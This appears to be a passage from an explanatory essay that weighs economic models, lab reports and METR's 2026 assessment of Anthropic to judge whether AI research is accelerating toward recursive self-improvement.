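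Their first model gave s = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power. Their second model accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, since a useful experiment on a larger AI model needs more computing power. It gave s = −0.10. A negative value makes little economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace computing power at all.

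Suppose research labour and computing power start out equally important, and a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour with the same computers. In the standard formula, research output becomes about 35 times as large if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, and does not change if it is zero. Gains from better AI researchers could compound strongly in the first case, but in the second they would stop until the laboratory got more chips. Data from four laboratories were not enough to determine which model was right.

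### Evidence from AI laboratories in 2026

In the October test by Owen and Bye, the best AI-made training method achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The result is evidence that the tested models could not yet replace researchers at that task. The test did not measure how much the models help researchers who choose the ideas themselves. It also covered only one invention, so it could not have shown compounding even if the models had succeeded.

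Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* is about a laboratory where people and AI work together. Chen and colleagues report that by May, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributed only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction to people, but said it had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help.

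The share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of acceleration. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project finishes only 1.67 times as fast. The few decisions that people still make may also be the ones that matter most. Once AI writes all the code, automating that task can bring no further gain.

The evaluation group METR examined the speed of progress more directly, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, where its staff interviewed employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and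 other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Outsiders cannot fully check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. But a single rise in the rate fits two explanations. AI may have automated part of the work once and made research permanently twice as fast, or each better model may be speeding up work on the next. If Anthropic's staff and computing power stayed the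 same, a rate that remained at 1.9 through several more generations of models would make the first explanation more likely, while a rate that kept rising would be evidence of compounding.
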